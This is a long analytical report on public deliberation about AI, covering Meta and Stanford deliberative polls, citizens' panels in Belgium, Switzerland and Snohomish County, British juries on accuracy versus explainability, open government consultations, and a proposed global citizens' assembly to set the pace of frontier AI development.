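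Most opinions did not move detectably. Of 144 comparisons with the control group, covering 36 proposals in each of four countries, 30 showed a statistically significant effect: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum did change some views, but the average usually ended close to where it would have been anyway. Chang and colleagues reply that an opinion that survives the counterarguments is also worth knowing. That holds if people engaged with those arguments, but an unchanged average doesn't show whether they did.

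### What participants learned about chatbots

Participants answered five questions about chatbots before and after the forum. The briefing contained all the answers.

| Share answering correctly | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 39.8% → 45.2% | 40.2% → 45.1% | 59.8% → 63.0% | 69.1% → 76.0% |
| Challenges of using chatbots | 23.1% → 26.3% | 30.8% → 43.4% | 33.4% → 46.6% | 51.2% → 63.4% |
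| An accurate definition of how chatbots work | 38.2% → 36.5% | 43.9% → 49.4% | 40.5% → 46.8% | 29.5% → 37.3% |
| What it means when chatbots have hallucinations | 25.3% → 32.7% | 39.5% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 49.6% |
| The kind of data used to train language models | 22.9% → 27.3% | 27.7% → 41.3% | 12.9% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |

People in every country learned the most about hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. A user can notice these without knowing how the software works. People learned less about how it works, and in all four countries more than half still could not pick out the accurate definition at the end. On questions with a single right answer, gains tended to come with fewer "don't know" responses, which suggests people were filling gaps in their knowledge rather than dropping false beliefs.

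The event also prompted people to try chatbots. The share of Americans who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and the share in the other countries rose by 7 to 12 percentage points.

Chang and colleagues found that chatbot users and non-users generally held similar views and moved in the same direction, though non-users were somewhat more cautious. The gaps were widest in the United States, where support among users was about 20 percentage points higher for humanlike chatbots and 20 to 30 points higher for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Age may explain part of this, since Americans under 45 were also 20 to 40 points more permissive about relationships involving chatbots.

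During the forum, users and non-users mostly moved towards each other's views, though in Brazil, for example, they ended further apart on whether chatbots could be offensive if users knew to expect it. The general pattern is encouraging for lay oversight because people who had never used a chatbot could follow the discussion and reach conclusions close to those of people who had.

### The forums of 2024 and 2025

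The next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. Participants wanted agents to remember earlier conversations and to suit the local culture. They also liked humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and they consistently preferred options with transparency and user control.

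Two summaries of this forum describe support for the use of memory differently. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says people supported it "especially if" there was transparency and user control, while Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* says "as long as". Only the second wording makes support conditional on these safeguards. The 2023 results from four other countries fit the second wording better. In each country, support for using past conversations was more than twice as high if users would be informed (in Brazil, for example, 78% against 30%).

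Two more forums followed in November 2025. One, on AI agents, involved Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that its 503 participants, from India and the United States, supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's final approval.

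The other poll concerned AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) analysed the answers of the 319 American participants. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to capture rose from 55% to 73%. Support for capture only at the user's direction rose from 73% to 86%. The report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so other influences may explain part of these changes.

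The knowledge test showed the same pattern as in 2023. The share of participants who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who could define hallucinations rose from 38% to 55%. The share who answered correctly about how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%. The report concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works.

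### Whether the missing knowledge mattered

One reading of these results is that participants needed to understand privacy and what is at stake in a decision, but not how AI works. Their answers varied sensibly with the circumstances. After the wearables forum, 84% of the Americans thought people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in private, but 80% wanted workplaces and schools to set the rules on their own premises. The Norwegians were less willing to accept AI in parole decisions than in arranging meetings, both before and after their event.

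Participants also picked up some technical facts that matter for policy without learning the details behind them. By the end of the 2023 forum, 69% of the Americans agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, up from 57%, although only 24% could say what kind of data that was.

The views may instead have been shallow, and responses to some of the 2023 proposals support this reading. Participants rated three kinds of source that a chatbot might draw on. Among the Americans, 65% approved of scientific papers and major news outlets, 65% of global authorities such as the World Health Organization, and 59% of the user's national organisations. A language model generates text from patterns in its training data and doesn't look up answers in a chosen source unless developers connect it to one. People who assume that chatbots always look up their answers will see the proposal as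 a simple instruction, and most of these participants could not describe how chatbots work. Approval of all three sources also doesn't help a developer decide what to do when the sources disagree.

Similarly, if a company has already trained a model on a conversation, deleting it from the chat history does not by itself remove what the model learned. Participants who didn't know this could have overestimated the control they were voting for.

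The technical literacy a participant needs depends on the proposal. A person can decide whether companies should ask for consent without knowing how a model works, but needs some of that knowledge to judge whether a particular control would work as intended. The organisers could have tested this by asking participants what they thought each proposal would do, then comparing the votes of those who answered correctly with the votes of those who didn't.

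### Whether the briefings persuaded

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose during every forum for which Stanford published the figures. Across the ten national samples polled between 2023 and 2025, the increase ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the United States, the share rose from 50% to 54% during the 2023 forum and from 38% to 47% during the 2025 forum.

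In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Siu says that the change in 2023 was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI, and sees this as a sign that informed discussion is valuable. But learning about a technology does not always make people like it more. Participants in the American forum on human enhancement and the recruited groups in *GM Nation?* both became more worried. In surveys, people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. A consistent rise in optimism at events run with a company that sells AI therefore needs an explanation, and one possibility is that the briefings were biased.

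Some of the evidence fits that suspicion. The share of participants who agreed that people will feel less lonely with chatbots rose from 44% to 54% in Spain and by 6 to 8 points in Germany and the United States. That is a prediction about the benefits of a very new product, and nobody could have had much evidence for it in 2023.

More of the evidence counts against the idea that the briefing was slanted. Participants also became more aware of bias and, in Germany and Spain, of risks to privacy. They turned against secret uses of their data and against glasses that record without being prompted, which a sales pitch would be unlikely to aim for. A slanted briefing should also push everyone the same way, but opinion sometimes moved in opposite directions. Support for drawing on the perspectives of international organisations, even where these conflict with local ones, fell from 70% to 62% in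 Brazil and rose from 47% to 55% in Spain. Support for AI also rose in Norway, where no technology company was paying.

The briefings probably weren't propaganda, then, but they may still have been biased in a subtler way. A list of arguments for and against each feature of a chatbot presupposes that the chatbot will exist. Participants may come away wary of particular features but more comfortable with the product as a whole.

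The technology used to run the events may also have influenced participants. In the wearables forum, 20% of the Americans agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. More than half had prepared by questioning a chatbot that could answer only from the briefing, so they could not learn from it about anything the briefing left out. The Cambridge board, by contrast, could seek evidence from anyone.

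Organisers could settle much of this with a fairly cheap experiment that randomly assigns each participant a briefing written by the industry's critics, one written by companies or a joint version. If all three groups ended up with similar views, the wording of the briefing would matter little.

### Who chose the questions

Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum. Its page about the programme says that suitable topics are significant, difficult and broad, and that Meta develops the educational materials with Stanford and other outside experts. This arrangement only partly meets Chwalisz's recommendation of a team at arm's length from the sponsor. For the industry-wide forum, academics and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. But the companies still supplied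 the starting point, as the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the aim as gathering feedback on questions that the AI industry was considering.

Most of the questions were therefore about how a product should behave. The 2023 participants could say whether a chatbot should seem human, but none of the proposals covered whether Meta should release one or who should inspect it first. Participants in the wearables forum also considered who should make the rules. Only 39% of the Americans wanted governments to decide how people use AI glasses in public, and 68% wanted people to decide for themselves, though 65% also opposed having no rules at all. Panels that draft their own recommendations on AI can write a proposal that reconciles such answers, but participants in a deliberative poll can only rate the options they are given.

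Narrow questions make the results usable, because a company can act on a finding about consent much faster than on a general wish for responsible AI. Meta says an earlier forum on its virtual worlds played a direct role in its decision to add a tool that detects speech and helps with muting. After the 2024 forum, it promised to publish more about how it uses the results and to report back to participants, but it remains free to ignore any result it dislikes. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) describes such company projects as clearly imperfect early steps that build experience and might lead to something with more impact, which seems about right.

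### The lack of an answer key

Neither the Norwegian nor the Meta researchers had an independent way to tell whether participants' final opinions were better than their first ones. Defenders of deliberative polling might say the researchers didn't need one, because the polls aim to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. *DeliberationBench* (2026) even uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users' views.

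This works only if the process is already known to be good. If a good opinion means whatever people think after deliberating, no deliberative poll can give a bad answer, however slanted its briefing. People in all four countries gave the 2023 group discussions more than 8 out of 10, but those ratings don't show that the process was good, because people can enjoy a discussion that misleads them.

The surveys also don't show whether the new opinions lasted, since people answered them at the end of the event or soon afterwards. Opinion outside the forums was also changing. Before any deliberation, the share of Americans who saw AI's impact as positive was almost 12 points lower in the 2025 sample than in the 2023 one, a bigger change than either American forum produced.

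Better tests are possible for decisions whose effects people can observe. If Norway's welfare agency tried out a model for sick-leave meetings, its records would show whether people returned to work sooner and whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. Researchers could then see whether participants had anticipated the problems that mattered. Meta could let participants use a chatbot for a month with the settings they voted for, then ask them again.

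## Citizens' panels and open consultations on AI

Other exercises on AI, unlike the Norwegian and Meta polls, have let panels draft their own recommendations or choose between AI systems for a particular job. The panels considered questions ranging from the future of AI in Europe to which software should match kidneys with patients, and what members needed to know varied as widely.

### Belgium: a vision without the technology

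In early 2024 Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate European laws. Its foreign ministry convened a panel of 60 Belgians, drawn by lot, for three weekends. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes the process and includes the text the panel wrote. The organisers posted 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 replies and deliberately over-represented young people, so 23 of the 60 members were aged 16 to 24.

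The panel's organisers asked citizens how they saw AI developing in Europe, what the risks and opportunities were, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers wanted a vision rather than recommendations, because technical proposals might soon be out of date. They also deliberately left explanations of how AI works out of the discussions, because they considered the citizens' expertise to be "social and human, not technological".

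The first weekend began with demonstrations rather than a lecture. Members saw 15 AI applications in fields such as health, defence, job placement and the media, talked to the presenters, and then wrote questions, which experts answered the next day. One question was "what is AI?", so the answers must have included some explanation of the technology. Members also heard a presentation on the AI Act, the EU's new law on AI. On the second weekend they discussed themes they had chosen themselves, again with experts. On the third, another group of experts criticised the drafts before the panel approved the final text.

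Members' average agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 out of 5 before the panel to 3.8 afterwards, while worry about the development of AI fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU takes these changes to confirm that citizens' panels transform people's attitudes, but there was no control group, and the demonstrations alone might explain much of the rise in trust. The organisers had avoided a formal introduction to AI because it would have framed the discussion, but watching 15 applications presented by the people who had brought them also framed it. More trust also doesn't mean better judgement, since the statement doesn't specify which systems people trust or what they trust them to do.

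In the survey, panel members' agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, close to complete disagreement. Yet in its message on work, the panel warned of lost pay, rising unemployment and a threat to many professions, and repeated an estimate that 7% of jobs will disappear. Perhaps members expected new jobs to make up for the losses, but the mismatch is a reason to interpret the survey cautiously.

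### How specific the Belgian messages were

Most of the panel's nine key messages are too general to act on. The first is "AI must help people without replacing them". Members could write that from their own experience of work, but an employer could not use it to tell when software that halves a team's workload has begun to replace people. Under most messages, the panel listed more concrete "avenues to explore", including an eco-label for AI systems and a right for the EU to check the data used to train models. It did not rank these ideas or estimate their costs.

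The panel's most precise message was that the AI Act should treat deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, as "high risk and not low risk". Members needed some policy knowledge to say this, because they had to know that the law sorts uses of AI by risk and where it had put deepfakes. Judging whether the change would help also takes some technical knowledge, because stricter duties on software companies would do little about someone who makes fakes at home with a free program. The panel also asked for penalties for people who make illegal deepfakes, which would cover that case if the police could find the person responsible. But negotiators had already finished work on the AI Act, so the panel's most usable advice came too late to change its text.

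Leaving out how AI works weakened the passage on defence. The panel wrote that AI systems are "rational and insensitive to emotions", and might therefore choose to stay out of a conflict when humans would not. But a model trained on human decisions or writing can reproduce human errors, and it pursues whatever its developers trained it to pursue. Members who knew this would have had reason to question the panel's claim, which is relevant to how much an army should leave to a machine.

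The members seem to have noticed that they lacked technical knowledge the organisers had assumed they could do without. Their message on education says that "we need to understand how AI works", and it lists where the data comes from and how a system is trained among the things everyone should learn.

The panel also acknowledged that it had not reached a fully developed vision on economic power and taxation, and proposed a separate citizens' panel on the subject. In the final vote, one member said the group didn't know enough to give the economy its own message. Another found it logical that they had little to say, because they were less informed about such things. They lacked knowledge of economics, such as who would end up paying a tax on profits from AI and whether it would raise enough to fund social security, which a lecture on machine learning would not have given them.

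Another member agreed with the message about human control of AI but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. The organisers did not record whether the subject, the pace or something else had made it difficult for him. Only one person gave this reason for abstaining, but people who cannot follow a discussion may be the least likely to say so.

Officials welcomed the panel's results but did not commit themselves to any of them. FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry that organised the panel, said the panel's vision would inform the policies of the European Commission and the Belgian government. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, the presidency's coordinator said the messages would help shape the European agenda on AI. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event*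 reports that Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the Commission, said at the closing event that "we should ensure we leave no one behind". The panel had used almost the same words, and an official can easily agree with such a general message. EU Belgian Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* was more candid, acknowledging that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the AI Act.

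### French-speaking Switzerland: a lecture first

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a four-day assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, held in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, sent a survey and an invitation to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered the survey, 177 were willing and available to take part. The organisers think the technical subject may have put off people who felt they didn't know enough about AI. If so, a lack of technical literacy, or of confidence in it, kept some people out before the briefing could help them.

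On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained the history of AI, how it works, its need for data, computing power and energy, and the debate over open models. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation and data security. After more expert talks on the second day, the assembly chose five issues, and working groups drafted proposals on each. The whole assembly debated and voted on the wording.

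The lecture did not clearly lead to better proposals than in Belgium. On jobs, the assembly told policymakers to "tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI". This is more specific than the Belgian message on work, but it also depends on economics. A tax office would have to show that AI, rather than a recession or a competitor, had caused the job losses. It would also have to decide whether the "provider" was the company that made the software or the one that used it to cut staff.

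Technical knowledge mattered more for a proposed label that would give "proof of human creation" through a tamper-proof digital signature, perhaps using a blockchain. A digital signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but people can also sign text that a chatbot produced. The label would need other evidence that a person wrote the contents, such as an author's drafts. Members had learned how AI works, but this proposal depended on cryptography. An expert could have pointed out the problem in a few minutes. Danish consensus conferences give experts that chance on the last day, but the Swiss programme had no session for experts to check the members' drafts.

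The organiser could also benefit from one of the proposals, which asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL, the centre's parent university, first among its examples. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may well have arrived with this view, since 57% of the people in the earlier survey had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The proposal would still be more convincing if it came from a panel that EPFL had not hosted and taught.

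As in Belgium, participants left with a more favourable view of AI. No government had commissioned the assembly or promised to answer it, and the final report records no official response. The centre says it will explore how the proposals might inform future debates.

### Snohomish County: rules for one government

A civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, considered how the county government should use AI. Local journalists had revealed that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy, and the county council passed a resolution supporting an assembly. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that the organisers, Civic Genius, posted 15,000 letters and that 40 residents took part. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*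 (2026), by a reporter who attended, gives 29, so 40 was probably the target.

The assembly met for three weekends in May and June 2026. Members heard from specialists in technology, law and government, then studied a list of the AI tools the county already used. These included licence plate readers and a program called Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask a caller. Several were surprised that the county had adopted so much AI without asking them.

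They also acted out scenes, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an automated system that did not treat the call as urgent. Such scenes teach people about effects in a way that a lecture cannot, but a scripted failure doesn't show how often real systems fail. The presenters at the Belgian demonstrations probably showed the technology mostly working, which would have the opposite weakness.

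No county employee spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the independence of the process. Several members and the councillor Nate Nehring would have liked to hear from staff. Laboratory technicians had taught the Cambridge board how people really behaved at work, and the county's IT staff could have done the same for Snohomish as witnesses, without gaining any control over the result.

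Members voted anonymously, and 35 recommendations reached the required 80% support. Members recommended that the county tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, disclose when staff use AI to answer emails, and leave final decisions to humans. They also recommended that residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. Members could reach all these conclusions by thinking about how they would want the county to treat them.

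A proposal about errors was harder. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred 5%. A single error rate can be badly misleading, even though choosing one looks like a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose a county checks 1,000 benefit applications and 30 of them are fraudulent. A program that never flags anyone is wrong only 3% of the time, so it would pass either test without catching any fraud. A good rule would set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and stricter ones for emergency calls than for drafting newsletters. Members could easily have understood this if somebody had told them, but they might not have known to ask.

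In Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, one of the speakers, Al Hleileh, recalls that assembly members asked whether a system could be wrong in a specific case and not just on average. They also asked what happens to their data if someone buys the company that holds it, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit. Hleileh, who runs a technology company that works with local governments, said that people in government technology usually ask about procurement and suppliers instead.

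The assembly best addressed its own limits by recommending a permanent "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees. One member, Mhindra Lukka, said the board should classify each system by risk and work out how to audit it. To recommend this, members needed only to recognise that they had left technical questions open and that new ones would come up.

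The most revealing vote was on a recommendation that AI should help the county's employees and never take over a whole department or type of job. It won 79% and failed, one vote short if all 29 members voted. Jessica Rhodes, a member who described herself as very much against AI, explained that the county could hardly keep every employee while also paying for software that did their work. The Belgian panel had approved a very similar message almost unanimously. The Snohomish members were writing a rule for a particular employer with a budget, so they had to consider what the principle would cost. The two groups surely differed in other ways, but people agree more easily on a broad question because nobody has to give anything up.

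The narrow remit also had a drawback. Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres, much as moderators had ruled out questions in the American forum on nanotechnology. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to append them to the report. This seems a sensible compromise, since the council received the objection without the whole assembly having to spend a weekend on it.

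The council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations, an assurance the Belgians and the Swiss did not have. The assembly presented its report on 8 July 2026, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognized the work a few days later. Recognition does not oblige the council to adopt anything. Councillor Jared Mead says that the council probably cannot adopt every recommendation but that he hopes to pass as many as possible (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). He also admits that most elected officials, himself included, have little idea how government uses AI. By June, the assembly's members may therefore have known more about the county's AI tools than the councillors who will judge their proposals.

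### Accuracy or explanation: two British juries

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 36 members in total, considered the narrowest question, which was whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The jurors' answers also bear on whether lay people themselves think they need to understand AI.

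Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers recruited mostly through a job website, then chose people to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match national opinion on automated decisions. They excluded anyone with substantial knowledge of the subject. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias towards either side.

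According to the Jefferson Center, which helped to design and run the juries, members spent the first two days on an introduction to AI, the relevant law, and two experts who argued for opposite priorities. They then considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and dealing with offenders in the criminal justice system. For each use they could choose one of three systems:

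- System A followed rules that people could trace from start to finish, but was less accurate than a human expert.
- System B, a "random forest" that combines many simple decision trees, was as accurate as a human expert. It could show which factors mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C used deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, and was more accurate than a human expert but gave almost no explanation.

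| Use | System A: full explanation | System B: partial explanation | System C: most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation. They reasoned that better diagnosis saves lives and better matching means fewer rejected kidneys. One juror compared being offered a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but don't need to know the order in which the balls came out.

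Jurors valued explanations more for job applicants, because an explanation could tell applicants how to do better next time, and valued accuracy less, because they doubted that there was a single best person for a job. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help an offender change and let people challenge a biased decision. Some doubted that AI could judge how likely anyone was to reoffend. Others pointed out that police officers are biased too, and that a machine might be fairer.

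So the jurors wanted an explanation when somebody could use it to improve their chances or contest the result. According to a summary by HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, most jurors saw no general need to explain automated decisions when people would not usually explain theirs. This supports the substitution argument, because it means lay people will accept a system they cannot understand if they believe it works better.

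However, the jurors could take the systems' accuracy for granted. The researchers had set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, and those levels did not necessarily reflect how well real systems performed. A real hospital would have to find out whether System C was better than its doctors, and for which patients. Amsterdam's welfare model seemed much fairer after its developers adjusted it, but the pilot then showed a new bias. Patients can do without an explanation only if someone competent has tested the system and the patients have reason to trust the tester.

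The jurors understood some of this. A few noticed that hospitals give kidneys only to people who are well enough for surgery, so the data would contain little information about sicker patients who might still benefit. To see the problem, a person has to know that a model learns from past cases. Jurors with no background in AI had learned this small piece of technical literacy and applied it within days. Most of them chose System C anyway, presumably because they thought the gain in accuracy was worth the risk.

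Professionals might have chosen differently from the juries. van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI. But the doctors didn't have to trade any accuracy for explanations, and they may want explanations partly because they have to answer for their decisions. It would be interesting to ask doctors the juries' exact question.

Running the same programme with two juries also gave a rare check on whether lay judgements are stable. The juries voted similarly on three of the four uses, but on recruitment the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B. Some of this difference could be chance, since there were so few jurors, but it is still a reason not to rely on a single panel when its members do not feel strongly.

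A difference in witnesses weakens the contrast between medicine and the other uses. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors, who could both explain how a mistake would harm patients. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Hearing from people affected by these decisions might have changed votes in either direction, since an innocent person whom the police had wrongly marked as dangerous could have argued for accuracy or for the right to an explanation.

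The question also assumed that accuracy and explanation conflict. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case nobody has to choose. The jurors needed little technical knowledge because the people who wrote the scenarios had already used theirs to describe the options. If a scenario had been wrong, the jurors would probably not have noticed, and their answer would have been wrong too, which is why the three overseers mattered so much. A panel with a broad question runs less of this risk, but its members have to supply more of the knowledge themselves.

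The juries had a clearer official effect than the other panels. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, helped to pay for them and used them in a project on explaining AI decisions. ICO (2019) set out the project's findings and plans for guidance to organisations. According to van der Veer and colleagues, the juries informed the final guidance. It advises organisations to consider the context in which they use AI and the effect on the people concerned, which fits the jurors' main conclusion. However, van der Veer and colleagues worked with the regulator, and other evidence also informed the guidance. The regulator could use the juries' answer straight away because it had guidance to write and a specific gap to fill.

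Researchers in Brussels have since tried a citizens' jury on an even narrower subject, the use of AI to distribute electricity during brownouts, when there is not enough power for everyone (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026, *Deliberating the algorithmic future*).

### Open calls for comment

Governments more often consult the public by publishing a document and inviting comments. Anyone may reply, but nobody has to learn anything first, and people take part only if they hear about the call and care enough to answer. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations on AI:

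| Country | Subject | Open for comments | Submissions | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Safe and responsible AI | 1 June – 4 August 2023 | 510 | Individuals (36%) |
| Colombia | National plan for ethical AI | 29 January – 6 February 2024 | 73 | Academics (58%) |
| United States | Publishing the weights of AI models | 20 February – 27 March 2024 | 326 | Individuals (74%) |

(The Australian percentage covers the 447 submissions that the government published.)

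Who replies to a consultation matters more than how many people do. Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for hearing from less than 1% of their people, but that is a poor test, since the British juries had only 36 members. The greater problem is that the replies came mainly from people who already followed the subject. Nearly 80% of the Colombian respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation. The American respondents look more like the general public, but "individuals" covers anyone who did not write for an organisation, including some who gave their occupation as systems engineer or artist. A third of the individuals were anonymous, and their comments strongly favoured open AI systems. Because respondents were not chosen by lottery, the government could not tell whether this view was common or held by a motivated group.

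None of the governments prepared people well. The American agency asked about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. Its call included background, definitions, nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused.

Colombia released its draft plan two days before the consultation began but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. Australia did better by providing a discussion paper and links to further reading, but its material assumed readers already knew the basics of AI governance. Australia also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller meetings. An inquiry had just reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government used an automated system to demand welfare repayments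 unlawfully. Aaronson and Moreno suggest the scandal may have made Australians keener to comment.

The comments had little visible effect. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. Officials said the comments had improved the plan but did not show where. The American agency said it had listened to concerns, but according to Aaronson and Moreno, its report did not explain how the comments had influenced it.

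Australia was a partial exception. Its interim response, in January 2024, summarised people's comments and linked their concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which at least showed people what had become of their comments, though it might have set up the expert group without them.

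Aaronson and Moreno recommend wider publicity, regular online town halls, more support for AI literacy and clear background material for anyone who wants to comment. Better material would help, but, as with *GM Nation?*, nobody would have to read it. The panels in Belgium and Snohomish included people who had known almost nothing about AI, because the organisers invited them, paid them and gave them time to learn.

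Open calls are still useful for finding technical mistakes, which panels do badly. A specialist who reads a draft may find an error that 40 residents and their invited experts would all miss, and might have spotted the flaw in the Swiss label. Governments could therefore hold an open call first, and organisers could use the arguments and corrections it collects to write a panel's briefing. This would have suited the American question well, because a jury doesn't need to answer 52 sub-questions to decide whether the benefits of a model that anyone can inspect and adapt outweigh the risk that nobody can take it back.

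## Proposals for citizen oversight of frontier AI

None of these panels had any say over how fast companies develop more powerful models. In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed that a global citizens' assembly should help set that pace. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had called for AI models to improve more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed within hours. Both also promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, much like employees have. Landemore and Tang think the race will continue anyway, because each company and government still fears the others will not slow down.

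### The race as a stag hunt

The proposals describe a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials argue against binding rules by warning that China would win if America slowed down, so ending the international race would remove the main excuse for the domestic one.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the rest go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing confidence in the others. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

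A company needs high confidence that its rivals will slow down before it does so itself. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. With one rival, the company should slow down only if the rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. With four rivals who decide independently, each must be more than about 93% likely to slow down, because slowing down is worth nothing if even one of them races.

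Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators can verify this, but they cannot reassure rivals while companies hire them and write the risk thresholds. The proposed assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments, so it could be a more credible witness.

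The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing against rivals who have slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, a company would do better to race no matter what the others did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone doesn't solve it, because knowing that rivals have slowed down makes racing more attractive. President Trump seems to see the contest with China this way. Hendrix quotes him as rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would reply that a lead is worth little if the race ends in disaster for the leader too. To persuade Trump, they would need evidence of how dangerous the models are, which has to come from evaluators rather than citizens.

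Citizens also can't check directly whether a company is keeping its promise, so they would be vouching for the evaluators' findings. This could be useful if they helped choose the evaluators and questioned them in public. But an assembly could not vouch to the US government for Chinese laboratories that its evaluators could not enter.

### Choosing and hearing a global assembly

Landemore and Tang want the assembly to represent humanity's diversity. In 2021, the organisers of a global citizens' assembly on climate change showed how a lottery could do this. They chose 100 places around the world by lottery, with more populous areas more likely to be picked, and had local organisations recruit several candidates near each one. A second, stratified lottery then selected the 100 members from these candidates.

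A global panel of 100 drawn in proportion to population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. That is fair to individuals, but American politicians would probably object to a panel with so few Americans judging mostly American companies. Better sampling can't solve this political problem, because giving the United States more seats would make the panel less representative of humanity.

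*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a global assembly alongside local ones. In August 2026 Landemore set out a faster plan with three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

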